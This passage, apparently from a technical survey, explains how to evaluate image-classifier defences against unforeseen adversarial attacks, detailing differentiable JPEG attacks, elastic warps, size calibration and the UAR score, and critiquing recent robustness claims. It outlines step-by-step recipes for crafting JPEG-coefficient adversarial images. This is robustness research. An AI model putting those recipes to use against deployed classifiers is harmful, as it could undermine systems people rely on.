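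Shin and Song put this approximate JPEG in front of a ResNet-50 and ran ordinary pixel attacks on the two together. They used the approximation only to compute gradients, and scored the attacks with TensorFlow's real JPEG encoder. Their test set was the first 1,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. With ten steps and an L∞ limit of 1 on the 0–255 scale, the classifier's accuracy was:

| Model used to compute the attack | No compression | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
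|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 70.7% | 66.3% | 64.7% | 60.2% |
| Classifier alone | 1.6% | 34.6% | 47.4% | 52.0% |
| Classifier with JPEG at quality 25 | 62.2% | 51.8% | 46.6% | 12.9% |
| All four settings together | 9.1% | 18.0% | 23.6% | 27.9% |

In the second row, the defence appears to succeed, raising accuracy under attack from 1.6% to 52.0%. In the third row, the defence fails at the JPEG quality the attacker planned for, but the same images do little harm at other settings. The attack in the last row combines the gradients from all four settings, giving more weight to those where it has not yet fooled the classifier. It works fairly well at every setting. With a limit of 3 instead of 1, it reduced accuracy to at most 10.6% at any setting.

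Shin and Song report in their abstract a success rate up to 691 times that of the baseline. The figure comes from a targeted attack with a limit of 7, where the baseline fooled the compressed classifier on 0.1% of images and the combined attack on 69.1%. The ratio is large mainly because the baseline rate is near zero. The 69.1% is more informative, and it is enough to show that the defence fails against an attacker who knows about it.

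### Optimising the coefficients

Shin and Song still searched over pixels, with a limit on how far each pixel could change. For them, JPEG was an obstacle between the attacker and the classifier. Kang and colleagues kept the differentiable version of the pipeline but moved both the search and the limit into the space of coefficients. Their attack, in its L∞ form, runs as follows:

1. Encode the image into its frequency coefficients, z.
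2. Start from a random change δ to the coefficients, with every value between −ε and ε.
3. Quantise z + δ, using a smooth replacement for rounding, and decode the result into an image.
4. Clip any colour value below 0 or above 255, since decoding can produce both.
5. Run the classifier on the image, compute its loss for a chosen wrong label, and trace the gradient back through the decoder to δ.
6. Move every value of δ by a fixed step in the direction that lowers this loss, cut it back to the range from −ε to ε, and return to step 3.

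In the October 2023 version, the search takes 80 steps of length 0.0024 on ImageNet. At the medium size, these steps could carry a coefficient across its allowed range about eight times. On CIFAR-10, the search takes 50 steps of the same length.

Even with δ set to zero, compression makes the output differ slightly from the original picture, so part of any drop in accuracy could come from compression alone. This effect is small at high quality settings, but Shin and Song's classifier lost six points of accuracy on unattacked images at quality 50. Testers can measure the effect by running clean images through the attack's encoder and decoder with δ set to zero.

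The August 2019 code of Kang and colleagues provides two further variants, which limit the L2 or the L1 norm of the whole set of coefficient changes. The ranges of ε look wildly different, but they are closer than they seem once the budget is spread over the 75,264 coefficients of an ImageNet picture:

| Variant | Sizes on ImageNet-100 | Change per coefficient if spread evenly, at the largest size | Sizes on CIFAR-10 |
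|---|---|---|---|
| L∞-JPEG | 0.0625 to 2 | 2 | 0.03125 to 1 |
| L2-JPEG | 8 to 256 | 0.93 | none given |
| L1-JPEG | 256 to 131,072 | 1.74 | 2 to 1,024 |

The variants differ in how far an attacker can concentrate the change. Suppose the coefficients are measured in quantization steps from the standard JPEG table. At its smallest size, 0.0625, the L∞ variant can shift a block's brightness by only an eighth of a grey level through the lowest-frequency coefficient. The L2 variant, at its smallest size of 8, could put all of its change into that coefficient in a single block and shift the block's brightness by 16 levels. The L1 variant, at its smallest size of 256, could turn one block from black to white with half of its allowed change. The L∞ variant therefore tends to add a faint texture to the whole picture, while the other two can damage a few places heavily.

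The L1 limit also makes the search harder. To bring a change back within an L∞ limit, the attack can trim each value separately, and for L2 it can shrink all the values by the same factor. L1 has no such simple rule. In the second edition, Kang and colleagues avoid this problem in their L1 pixel attack by using the Frank–Wolfe algorithm. At each step, the algorithm treats the loss as a linear function and finds the allowed change that lowers it most, which under an L1 limit means changing a single value by the full amount allowed. It then moves part of the way towards that change. A weighted average of two allowed changes is also allowed, so the search stays within the limit.

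The second edition kept only the L∞ variant of the JPEG attack, with the same maximum size of 2. The October 2023 edition also uses an L∞ limit, with sizes of 1/255, 3/255 and 6/255 on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

### What the sizes measure

The second edition states that the attack perturbs the coefficients and then quantises them, but it doesn't give the scale on which the limit ε applies. An ε of 2 could mean two units of a raw frequency coefficient or two steps of the quantisation table. For the lowest frequency, two raw units are a change of a quarter of a grey level, while two table steps are a change of 4 grey levels. For the highest frequency, the change from two table steps is about a hundred times larger than from two raw units.

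The accuracies that Kang and colleagues published in August 2019 suggest that ε is measured in quantisation steps rather than raw coefficient values. If ε = 2 limited the raw coefficients of an image with values from 0 to 255, the L2 norm of the change in the brightness channel could be at most 2 × √50,176, or 448, because the DCT preserves the L2 norm. Adding the largest possible changes in both colour channels would bring the L2 norm of the whole pixel change to about 1,640. But Kang and colleagues trained a model that kept 59.1% accuracy against L2 changes of up to 2,400, which would include all of these changes. Models trained specifically against the JPEG attack should then do about as well, but the best of them reached 1.1%.

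The unit must therefore be larger than one unit of a raw coefficient, and dividing the coefficients by the quantisation table would make it larger. This isn't quite a proof, because rounding after the change can turn a small change into a whole step for coefficients near a halfway point. We also can't infer the quality setting, which scales every step, from this argument.

The 2023 sizes do not convert to the 2019 sizes by a factor of 255. If they did, they would be 1, 3 and 6 steps of the table, and the medium setting would be 1.5 times as strong as the strongest in 2019, which defeated even models trained against it. But a ResNet-50 trained only against L2 changes to pixels keeps 39.7% accuracy at the medium 2023 setting, on the harder task with 1,000 classes. Software that stores pixel values between 0 and 1 often uses fractions of 255, so the encoder may work on that scale, in which case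 3/255 would correspond to 3 raw units on the 0–255 scale.

A tester can check in a few minutes whether an implementation's perturbations are in units of quantisation steps or raw coefficients. The tester encodes a plain grey image with values on the 0–255 scale, adds 1 to the lowest-frequency brightness coefficient of one block, decodes the image with rounding switched off, and measures how much the pixel values change. A change of 2 levels means the units are steps of the standard table at quality 50, and a change of 0.8 means they are steps at quality 80. A change of an eighth of a level means they are raw coefficients.

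Switching rounding off matters because, with exact rounding, a small change usually has no effect. A coefficient that starts at a whole number must move by half a step before the decoded picture changes, and several of the 2019 sizes are smaller than that, but a coefficient that starts at 3.49 jumps a full step after a change of 0.02. Most ImageNet pictures were stored as JPEG files, but resizing them to 224 by 224 moves their coefficients away from whole numbers. If the attacked image still lies on its original JPEG grid and the attack uses the same table, every coefficient starts where the slope of the cubic function is zero. The search would then begin with almost no gradient and would rely on the random start in step 2 to move the coefficients away from those points.

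### Better replacements for rounding

The weakness at whole numbers is one reason why researchers have tried other functions. Rounding x is the same as subtracting a sawtooth wave from it, and a Fourier series approximates that wave with K sine terms:

$$\lfloor x\rceil\approx x-\frac1\pi\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{(-1)^{k+1}}{k}\sin(2\pi kx)$$

*Neural Imaging Pipelines* (2019), a work on detecting manipulated photographs, tried a version with five terms and settled on a simpler curve, x − sin(2πx)/2π. A fourth option is the straight-through estimator, borrowed from networks with heavily rounded weights. It rounds exactly when computing the image but pretends, when computing the gradient, that rounding did nothing. For the coefficient of 2.3125 from earlier, the options compare as follows:

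| Function | Output for 2.3125 | Slope at 2 | Slope at 2.3125 | Slope near 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rounding | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cubic | 2.03 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| Fourier series, five terms | 2.05 | −1 | 0.35 | 11 |
| Single sine | 2.17 | 0 | 1.38 | 2 |
| Straight-through | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The Fourier series follows the rounded values closely, but its slope has the wrong sign at whole numbers, so a search that relied on it there would push coefficients in the wrong direction. The single sine is less accurate, but its slope is much better behaved. The straight-through estimator gives the exact rounded value and its gradient never vanishes, though it gives the same slope to a coefficient about to round to a new value as to one that will round back to its old value.

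These differences make it risky to choose a function by how well it imitates rounding. *Generating Robust Adversarial Examples against Online Social Networks (OSNs)* (2023) compared the cubic and Fourier versions by their average error on 1,000 ImageNet images. That is a sensible way to test how well a function predicts what a compressed picture will look like. But an attacker needs slopes that lead to lower accuracy under real compression, and a function with a small error can be bad at providing them.

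JPEG has other awkward steps besides rounding the coefficients. Real encoders also round the scaled quantisation table to whole numbers, and decoders clip pixel values to the permitted range. *Differentiable JPEG: The Devil is in the Details* (Reich et al., 2024) examines such overlooked details, and the JPEG function in Kornia builds on that work. A tester writing a JPEG attack today can start from that function instead of reimplementing the pipeline from Shin and Song's appendix.

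Most of the recent work, like Shin and Song's, aims to make attacks that survive compression, and has little to do with testing defences against unforeseen attacks. Social networks compress nearly everything users upload. The 2023 work on social networks found that Facebook used quality 92 for most of the images the researchers sent. Soares de Souza, Meißner and Geierhos argue in *Towards JPEG-Compression Invariance for Adversarial Optimization* (2025) that web applications in general also compress images, which rules out many uses of finely tuned attacks.

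Some of these attacks protect the people in the pictures. *TAFIM* (2021) adds patterns to portraits that disrupt face-editing programs, and compares three approximations of rounding to keep the patterns working after compression. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) does something similar against DreamBooth, a technique that teaches an image generator to depict a particular person from a few photographs. It uses the straight-through estimator to shift its changes into the low and middle frequencies, which compression preserves. The 2019 coefficient attack instead puts most of its budget into the high frequencies. A defence could do well against one and badly against the other, although both involve JPEG and use gradients.

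### Attacks that use the rounding itself

The methods so far work around rounding. In *On Generating JPEG Adversarial Images* (2021), Shi, Li and colleagues use it to carry out the attack. An ordinary encoder rounds 2.3125 to 2, but theirs uses the gradient of the classifier's loss and may round to 3 if that would increase the loss more. Both the fast and iterative versions of their attack produce valid whole-number coefficients, so the attacker can save the result as a JPEG file without losing any of the changes. Sielmann's *Adversarial Attacks and Defense based on JPEG Coefficients* (2023) also perturbs the coefficients directly.

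The JPEG attack keeps the quantisation steps fixed and optimises the coefficients. AdvDrop, an attack from 2021, optimises the steps instead, so it removes detail from the picture rather than adding a pattern of its own. For example, the earlier coefficient of 37 decodes to 40 with a step of 10, to 32 with a step of 16, to 25 with a step of 25, and to 0 with a step of 80. Making some steps coarser and others finer changes which details are kept, and AdvDrop searches for the steps that make the classifier fail. The method assumes that people hardly miss fine detail, while a classifier may depend on it.

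The starting image restricts AdvDrop more than it restricts the JPEG attack. AdvDrop's rounding can move a coefficient by at most half a step, and a coefficient of zero stays at zero whatever the step size. In a patch of clear sky, nearly all the coefficients are close to zero, so AdvDrop has almost nothing to remove, whereas the JPEG attack can add a visible texture. AdvDrop instead removes detail from fur, foliage and other textured areas. Compressing the image again cannot restore that detail, so compression offers little defence against AdvDrop.

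## Deciding whether an attack is unseen by the defence

An attack tests generalisation only if the defender has not prepared for it. A model adversarially trained on the elastic attack will usually do well against that attack, but its score is weak evidence of how it would perform against an unfamiliar one. Code for both the elastic and JPEG attacks has been public since 2019, so whether either is unseen depends on how the defender built and chose the model.

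### The rule and how defenders break it

The rule of Kaufmann and colleagues, that a defender may not use the test attacks, settles some cases and leaves others open.

| What the defender does | Position in the October 2023 edition |
|---|---|
| Trains on images altered by the test attack | Forbidden |
| Tunes settings to raise accuracy under the test attack | Forbidden by the same wording |
| Stops training when accuracy under the test attack peaks | Not named, but also a use of the attack |
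| Trains on randomly warped or JPEG-compressed images | Left open |
| Tries several defences and reports the best scorer | Not discussed |

Tuning and early stopping can raise a score a lot, even though neither trains the model on an attacked image. In August 2019, Kang and colleagues trained two models on L∞ changes of size 8 and elastic warps of size 4 together, with identical settings except for the random seed. One model kept 74% accuracy on elastic validation images and the other 44%. Picking the seed by its elastic score would have added 30 points without improving the method. In a similar run, elastic validation accuracy fell as training went on, so the stopping point also affects the score. These are extreme cases, since ordinary adversarial training on one attack gave steadier results.

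When a tester picks the defence with the highest score, that score is also likely to be partly luck. Suppose ten defences are all truly 40% accurate under the elastic attack, and a tester measures each on its own sample of 1,000 images. Each measurement has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the highest of the ten scores will be about 2.4 points too high on average. With 50,000 images each, the size of ImageNet's validation set, this overestimate shrinks to about 0.3 points. But a larger test set doesn't help if the top defence is better against elastic warps and no better against other attacks.

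Selecting models by their test results does less harm when it favours the baselines over the new defences. For one comparison on ImageNet-100, Kaufmann and colleagues chose the norm-trained baselines that had done best on their full benchmark, which made it harder for the newer defences to compare well.

Augmentation, or training on randomly altered copies of images, is the hardest case. Kaufmann and colleagues test several augmented models and do not restrict which alterations a defender may use. A defender who adds random warps has plainly foreseen warping, and every such warp within the size limit produces an image that the elastic attack could also produce. One could still argue that random warps differ from the attack because they are not chosen to fool the model and seldom produce large displacements. For JPEG, no defence can entirely avoid prior exposure to compression, because most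 ImageNet photographs were already JPEG files. The sensible course is to allow such augmentation, disclose it, and report the score with and without it.

Some of the benchmark's own baselines need the same check. Kaufmann and colleagues list some CIFAR-10 models labelled StAdv, the name of the warping attack from which they adapted their elastic attack. If those models were trained on stAdv, as the label suggests, their elastic scores do not measure robustness to an unforeseen attack.

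### Eleven attacks for tuning

Kaufmann and colleagues leave the eleven attacks outside their core eight for tuning defences and for fuller evaluation of new techniques. A defender can train several candidates, compare them on the eleven, fix every setting, and only then test the chosen one on the core eight. Any of the eleven that guided the tuning no longer counts as unseen for that defence.

Three of the eleven attacks closely resemble the elastic attack. Whirlpool swirls the pixels of an image, and Klotski cuts the image into blocks and slides each one. Edge changes pixel values only along the outlines of objects, where elastic warps also change pixels most. Tuning on these three is allowed, but it favours settings that help against moved content and altered edges. A defender who cares mainly about the elastic result should leave them out. None of the eleven resembles the JPEG attack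 as closely, though Blur removes fine detail and FBM adds layers of noise at different frequencies.

The held-out attacks also differ between editions. Kang and colleagues recommended fog as a test in August 2019, but the October 2023 edition includes it among the eleven attacks used for tuning. A defender who tunes on those eleven attacks therefore cannot count fog as unseen when running the 2019 tests.

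### How new is the attack?

An attack can satisfy the rule and still be very similar to the one a model trained on.

| Training | Test | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| L∞, ε = 4 | L∞, ε = 8 | The size |
| L∞ | L1 or L2 | The norm |
| L∞-JPEG | L2-JPEG | The norm on the coefficients |
| Random warps | Elastic attack | The search for the worst warp |
| L∞ | Elastic attack | The kind of change |

If a model is trained against L∞ attacks and tested on L1 or L2 attacks, the norm is new, but the attacker still adds numbers to pixel values. The test still tells us something, because an L1 attacker can put the whole budget into a few pixels. But it doesn't measure how the model handles attacks that move the image's content, such as elastic attacks.

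The JPEG attack falls somewhere between a new norm and a new kind of change, which may be why the L2-trained ResNet-50 of October 2023 does much better against it than against the elastic attack.

### Correlation between attacks

Kang and colleagues measured in August 2019 how much two attacks overlap as tests. They took models adversarially trained on different attacks and computed each one's UAR, its accuracy under an attack relative to that of models trained on the attack. For each pair of attacks A and A′, they then computed the correlation between the two sets of scores. In its usual form, this is

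$$r=\frac{\sum_k (a_k-\bar a)(a'_k-\bar a')}{\sqrt{\sum_k (a_k-\bar a)^2\;\sum_k (a'_k-\bar a')^2}}$$

where a_k and a′_k are the scores of defence k on the two attacks, and the bars mark averages. If r is near 1, the defences that do well on A also do well on A′, so running the second attack adds little. Dividing by the accuracy of the trained models has no effect on r, because it rescales all the scores for an attack by the same factor.

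For each pair, they left out the models trained on A or A′, so both attacks were unforeseen for each of the seven defences left in the calculation.

Scores against the different norm attacks were highly correlated. Scores against fog, snow and Gabor noise (a pattern of fine stripes) were also highly correlated among themselves, which is not obvious from the images. Elastic and fog scores had low correlations with the norm attacks and with each other. Kang and colleagues therefore recommended L1, L2-JPEG, Elastic and Fog as a starting point.

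The result supports testing beyond norms, but it rests on only seven defences. By a standard approximation, a measured correlation of 0.9 from seven independent points is compatible with a true value from about 0.46 to 0.99, and a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true value from about −0.75 to 0.75. The seven were also not a random sample, since all of them came from adversarial training with the same network. The argument is stronger for the elastic attack than for JPEG, because Kang and colleagues single out only Elastic and Fog for their low correlations.

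### Random corruptions are no substitute

Warping or compressing test images at random would take much less compute than optimising an attack against each model. Kaufmann and colleagues compared the random and optimised versions on six ResNet-50 networks in October 2023. They also tested the networks on ImageNet-C, a collection of everyday corruptions. AugMix, DeepAugment and Mixup are augmentation methods, and the last two networks are norm-trained.

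| Training | Accuracy, unoptimised attacks | Accuracy, optimised attacks (UA2) | ImageNet-C error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55.2 | 1.6 | 76.7 |
| AugMix | 59.1 | 3.5 | 65.7 |
| DeepAugment | 60.2 | 3.0 | 61.1 |
| Mixup | 59.9 | 4.8 | 69.2 |
| L2, ε = 5 | 43.2 | 13.9 | 89.0 |
| L∞, ε = 8/255 | 40.6 | 10.0 | 85.1 |

The standard network beats the L2-trained one by 12 points when the attack's variables are random but loses by 12 when they are optimised. A tester who used only random variables would choose the wrong model for an environment with attackers. This reversal appears when norm-trained models are compared with the rest. But among the four models without adversarial training, the standard network comes last on both tests.

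The L2-trained network scores lower under random changes largely because it is less accurate on clean images, at 56.1% compared with 76.1% for the standard network. Random changes lower its accuracy by only 13 points, compared with 21 for the standard network, so it is steadier even under random changes.

Kaufmann and colleagues link ImageNet-C results to the optimised attacks in a caption but to the unoptimised attacks in the main text. The numbers support the main text. Across the six models, ImageNet-C error has a correlation of −0.93 with accuracy on unoptimised attacks, so models that do well on ImageNet-C also tend to do well on those attacks. Its correlation with accuracy on optimised attacks is +0.82, so models with more ImageNet-C errors tend to resist optimised attacks better.

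A separate experiment in the same edition gives figures for JPEG and elastic individually, on 1,000 images:

| Model | Clean | JPEG, random | JPEG, optimised | Elastic, random | Elastic, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.2 | 74.3 | 0 | 62.8 | 22.2 |
| ViT-small | 78.5 | 78.0 | 0 | 70.2 | 8.2 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-tiny | 82.1 | 82.2 | 0 | 75.2 | 23.2 |
| Swin-small, trained on L∞ | 71.1 | 71.6 | 42.0 | 62.0 | 17.9 |

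Random JPEG changes at this size change no model's accuracy by more than a percentage point, so the test just measures clean accuracy again. The L∞-trained Swin ranks last on it, although Swin is the only one of the four models with any accuracy left under the optimised JPEG attack. Swin's rank changes less with elastic attacks, from last under random warps to third under optimised ones. The optimised attacks in this experiment seem weaker than the benchmark's usual ones, since ResNet-50 averages 13.2% accuracy across the eight attacks here and 1.6% in the main results.

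Other researchers had proposed resistance to everyday corruptions as an easily computed indicator of adversarial robustness, so in August 2019 Kang and colleagues tested their adversarially trained models on ImageNet-C. They used 19 corruptions at five levels of severity, with the ImageNet-100 classes. Training on small attacks generally raised average accuracy above that of an undefended model, but training on large attacks often lowered it, which they attributed mostly to the loss of clean accuracy.

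Training could make a model better at resisting an attack but less accurate on the ordinary corruption of the same name. As Kang and colleagues trained on larger JPEG attacks, models resisted the JPEG attack better but became less accurate on ordinary JPEG-compressed images, though they were still more accurate than undefended models. Training on large elastic attacks also began to reduce accuracy on random elastic warps. Almost every adversarially trained model did worse than an undefended one on fog, contrast and brightness, even though a brightness change varies only one number.

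### Two recent claims of unseen robustness

In *AMRM-Pure*, Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a purifier, a network that cleans an image before it reaches the classifier, against L∞ attacks. They then test it on "unseen threats", which are L1 changes of size 12 and L2 changes of size 1, with colour values between 0 and 1. On CIFAR-10, their best version keeps 65.11% accuracy under L1 and 73.57% under L2, compared with 44.30% and 60.80% for DiffPure, an earlier purifier.

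These attacks overlap heavily with the ones used in fine-tuning. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. Spread evenly across them, the L2 budget changes each value by 4.6/255 and the L1 budget by 1/255, both well inside the L∞ limit of 8/255 at which Dou and colleagues test. However, an L1 attacker can also change twelve values from 0 to 255, which is far outside that limit, so the test does include some new perturbations.

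The best evidence of transfer is a comparison of the purifier before and after fine-tuning. Its L∞ accuracy rose from 50.57% to 62.13% and its L2 accuracy from 64.53% to 73.57%, so most of the benefit of L∞ training carried over to another norm. That is a real result about pixel changes, and Dou and colleagues report nothing comparable for warps or JPEG coefficients. There is some reason to doubt that it would extend to warps. The purifier repairs an image by adding a pixel change with a small L∞ limit, while undoing a warp at a sharp edge can take a large one. (It might still help, since the classifier doesn't need an exact repair.)

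Selection may also have raised the L∞ figure. Dou and colleagues tried four numbers of purification steps, and accuracy under attack was 49.22%, 51.34%, 62.13% and 58.22%. Their headline result uses the third setting, the best of the four. They may have fixed that setting beforehand, but a reader can't assume they did.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) is much broader, covering 40 pretrained networks, two training losses and three ways of fine-tuning on six small datasets, for 7,200 measurements in all. Training uses L∞ attacks of size 4/255. Testing uses five conditions: clean images, L∞ attacks, L1 attacks, L2 attacks, and a pool of 11 common corruptions that includes random elastic warps and JPEG compression.

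The text is too generous in describing all five tests as unseen during training. Clean images are not an attack, and the L∞ test uses the same norm and size as the training attack. These two tests make up two-fifths of the maximum total score. L1 and L2 are new norms. The corruptions are mostly new kinds of change, but nobody optimised them against the models, and training already varied brightness and contrast, two of the eleven corruptions.

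A reader also cannot recover an elastic or JPEG result from the pooled score. The test procedure cycles through the corruptions, one per image, so a test set of 1,000 images contains only about 91 elastic images and 91 JPEG images. Accuracy measured on 91 images would have a standard error of about five percentage points.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* also uses correlation. It averages the absolute rank correlations between the five conditions and treats the result, 0.795, as a sign of consistent robustness, whereas Kang and colleagues would take it as a sign that the tests are redundant. Both readings are possible, because networks that are better classifiers overall would tend to score higher in every condition. Taking absolute values is a further problem because a strong trade-off between two conditions would count as much as strong agreement.

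The results do support advice on choosing a network and a loss when training images are scarce and the threats are norm attacks and everyday corruptions. For example, large convolutional networks did best under full fine-tuning. Whether that ranking would hold under optimised elastic or JPEG attacks is unknown, and the reversal among the ResNet-50 networks is a good reason not to assume it would.

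### Questions to ask of a claim

- Which attacks, at which sizes, did the defender train on, and did the pretrained weights come from a model that had already had adversarial training?
- Which accuracy decided the settings, the stopping point and the random seed?
- Did any augmentation bend, shift, rotate or recompress the training images?
- Does the test change images in a new way, or only measure the same kind of change with a different norm?
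- Did the tester optimise the attack against this particular model, including any step that cleans the image first?
- Is there a separate score for each attack, and how many images does it rest on?
- How many versions of the defence did its developers run on the test before choosing the one they reported?

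## Choosing perturbation sizes and computing the score

After establishing that a defence never used the elastic or JPEG attack, the tester chooses how large to make the attack. A test separates good defences from bad ones only at intermediate sizes, because almost any classifier withstands a warp of a hundredth of a pixel and none withstands a warp that scrambles the picture. The useful range of sizes differs from attack to attack.

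### Why one size misleads

Testing a defence at only one perturbation size can mislead, as the half-black, half-white picture from the section on the elastic attack shows. Shifting the picture sideways by a quarter of a pixel, the smallest elastic size in 2019, gives a change with an L2 norm of about 1,650, which is within the range covered by training against L2 changes of up to 4,800. Shifting it by 16 pixels, the largest size, gives a norm of about 26,000, far outside that range. A tester who tried only the small shift would conclude that L2 training protects against warping, while one who tried only the large shift would conclude that it has no effect.

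In May 2019, Kang and colleagues demonstrated the same problem with their own results. They deliberately dropped the small sizes of the L1, elastic and JPEG attacks and the large sizes of the L∞ and L2 attacks from their full grid of trained models and attacks. In the remaining results, training against other attacks seemed to give almost no robustness to the elastic attack. The L1 attack also looked stronger than the L∞, L2 and JPEG attacks, but only because its weak settings were missing. In the full grid, training against other attacks, including L2, does help against weak elastic attacks.

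Testing a wide range of sizes can also reveal harm that testing a single size would miss. In the same grid, training on elastic warps of size 4 or more generally raised accuracy against elastic attacks of those sizes but lowered it against every other attack.

### The 2019 calibration

To find a suitable range for each attack, Kang and colleagues measured how well adversarial training copes with it at each size. Their August 2019 edition describes this procedure for ImageNet-100:

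1. Choose a smallest size so weak that a model trained against it is nearly as accurate under attack as an ordinary model is on clean images.
2. Double the size repeatedly, and adversarially train a ResNet-50 at each size.
3. Stop when the accuracy of a model trained against the attack falls below 25%, or when people can no longer recognise the images.
4. Test the trained models at every size. The best accuracy at each size is the adversarial training accuracy, or ATA.
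5. Keep the six sizes whose ATA values best match those of the L∞ attack at sizes 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32.

Step 4 needs the whole set of models because the most accurate model against attacks of a given size was usually trained with a larger maximum size. During training, the size limit for each batch is a random number between zero and the maximum. A model trained with a maximum of 8 therefore has an average limit of 4, and it may be more accurate against attacks of size 4 than a model trained with a maximum of 4.

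In step 5, "best match" means the smallest total of absolute differences:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{6}\big|\,\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)-\mathrm{ATA}(L_\infty,2^{k-1})\,\big|$$

For the elastic attack, doubling from 0.25 to 16 gives seven sizes, and the final set of six leaves out 1. The table below shows the August 2019 values for ImageNet-100. Each cell gives the size, then the ATA in per cent.

| Attack | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | ATA sum |
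|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 1: 84.6 | 2: 82.1 | 4: 76.2 | 8: 66.9 | 16: 40.1 | 32: 12.9 | 362.8 |
| Elastic | 0.25: 85.9 | 0.5: 83.2 | 2: 78.1 | 4: 75.6 | 8: 57.0 | 16: 22.5 | 402.3 |
| L∞-JPEG | 0.0625: 85.0 | 0.125: 83.2 | 0.25: 79.3 | 0.5: 72.8 | 1: 34.8 | 2: 1.1 | 356.2 |
| L2-JPEG | 8: 84.8 | 16: 82.5 | 32: 78.9 | 64: 72.3 | 128: 47.5 | 256: 3.4 | 369.4 |

The smallest sizes meet the requirement in step 1. In the October 2023 edition of Kaufmann and colleagues' paper, an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 classified 88.7% of clean ImageNet-100 images correctly, about three percentage points more than the ATA at the smallest elastic size.

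The match to L∞ is close for the first three sizes and less close after that. At the fifth size, the best elastic-trained model keeps 57.0% accuracy under the elastic attack, while the best L∞-trained model keeps 40.1% under the L∞ attack. Doubling the size at each step is also a coarse way to search. The ATA for L∞-JPEG falls from 72.8% to 1.1% in two doublings, so only one tested size lies on the steep part of the curve. With 100 classes, 1.1% is about what a classifier would get by giving every image the same label.

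For CIFAR-10, Kang and colleagues used a ResNet-56 and stopped doubling at 40% instead of 25%, because there are fewer classes. Their code page gives these values:

| Attack | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | ATA sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 1: 91.0 | 2: 87.8 | 4: 81.6 | 8: 71.3 | 16: 46.5 | 32: 23.1 | 401.3 |
| Elastic | 0.125: 87.4 | 0.25: 81.3 | 0.5: 72.1 | 1: 58.2 | 2: 45.4 | 8: 27.8 | 372.2 |
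| L∞-JPEG | 0.03125: 89.7 | 0.0625: 87.0 | 0.125: 83.1 | 0.25: 78.6 | 0.5: 69.7 | 1: 35.4 | 443.5 |

Here the fifth JPEG size is much milder than the fifth L∞ size, with an ATA of 69.7% against 46.5%. Calibrated sizes are therefore only roughly comparable across attacks, and the fifth size of one attack may be harder than the fifth size of another.

Kang and colleagues found that judging perturbation sizes by eye is unreliable when the attacked model is undefended. Many attacks, especially L1-JPEG, make changes that look small against an undefended model but large against a defended one. At a fixed L∞ size of 32, the visible damage grew with the perturbation size used to train the target model. The elastic attack was a notable exception. Anyone choosing JPEG sizes by eye should therefore look at images optimised against a robust model.

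### What it costs

Evaluating a model on ImageNet-100 against one attack at one size takes about one hour on an NVIDIA V100 GPU. Adversarially training one model takes more than 192 GPU-hours, or over a day on a machine with eight GPUs. Kang and colleagues have published their ATA values, so testing a new defence on the six elastic and six L∞-JPEG sizes takes about 12 GPU-hours and requires no training.

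Calibrating a new attack takes far more compute. Using seven sizes, as for the elastic attack, requires training seven models, which takes at least 1,344 GPU-hours, and running 49 evaluations to test every model at every size. Training for the elastic attack probably took more GPU-hours than this, because it uses three times as many search steps per image as training on the other attacks.

The code page has separate scripts for finding the ATA values from a set of results, picking the six sizes and computing the score. It also links to the trained ResNet-50 models. A tester can run a new implementation of the elastic attack on those models before trying it on a new defence. If the models' accuracy is well above the published ATA values, the new implementation is weaker than the original or measures size differently.

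### UAR and mUAR

For a model M and attack A with six calibrated sizes, UAR (unforeseen attack robustness) is

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A,M)=100\cdot\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

where Acc is the model's accuracy under the attack at that size. The formula on the code page omits the factor of 100, so a score of 61 may appear in the software's output as 0.61.

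In this example for the elastic attack on ImageNet-100, the accuracies in the second row are invented, but the ATA values are the real ones from August 2019.

| Elastic size | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented model's accuracy | 80 | 74 | 52 | 30 | 9 | 1 | 246 |
| ATA | 85.9 | 83.2 | 78.1 | 75.6 | 57.0 | 22.5 | 402.3 |
| Accuracy as a percentage of ATA | 93 | 89 | 67 | 40 | 16 | 4 | |

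The UAR is 100 × 246/402.3, or 61. Testing only the two smallest sizes would have given the same model a UAR of 91, and testing only the two largest would have given it 13. Because the score depends so much on which sizes are tested, Kang and colleagues fix the set in advance.

The bottom row of the table also shows how UAR weights the sizes. Write r for the model's accuracy at a size divided by the ATA there. Then

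$$\mathrm{UAR}=100\cdot\frac{\sum_k \mathrm{ATA}_k\, r_k}{\sum_k \mathrm{ATA}_k}$$

so UAR is a weighted average of these ratios, with the ATA values as weights. The sizes that adversarial training handles easily count most, and the sizes that defeat it hardly count.

The L∞-JPEG score depends mostly on the smaller perturbation sizes. The four smallest account for 320.3 of the ATA sum of 356.2, or 90%. The fifth accounts for almost all the rest, and the largest for only 0.3%. A model that matched the ATA at the four smallest sizes and got every image wrong at the two largest would still score 90. On the elastic attack, the same pattern would give 80. A high L∞-JPEG score is therefore weak evidence of resistance to large JPEG attacks, and the only remedy is to publish the six accuracies with the score.

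A plain average of the six ratios would weight every size equally and give the invented model a score of 51 instead of 61. But ratios are unstable where the ATA is tiny. ImageNet-100 has 5,000 validation images, so an ATA of 1.1% represents about 55 of them. Sampling error alone is about 0.15 points there, enough to move the ratio at that size by 13 points. UAR reduces the effect of this noise on the score by summing the accuracies before dividing.

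A UAR of 100 means the defence does as well overall as training on the attack itself. Even models trained on the attack usually score below 100, because the ATA uses the best model at each size and one model is rarely best at all of them. In the second edition, ResNet-50s trained on elastic attacks of maximum size 2, 4 and 8 had elastic UARs of 68, 81 and 91.

The second edition also averages UAR over six held-out attacks to give mUAR:

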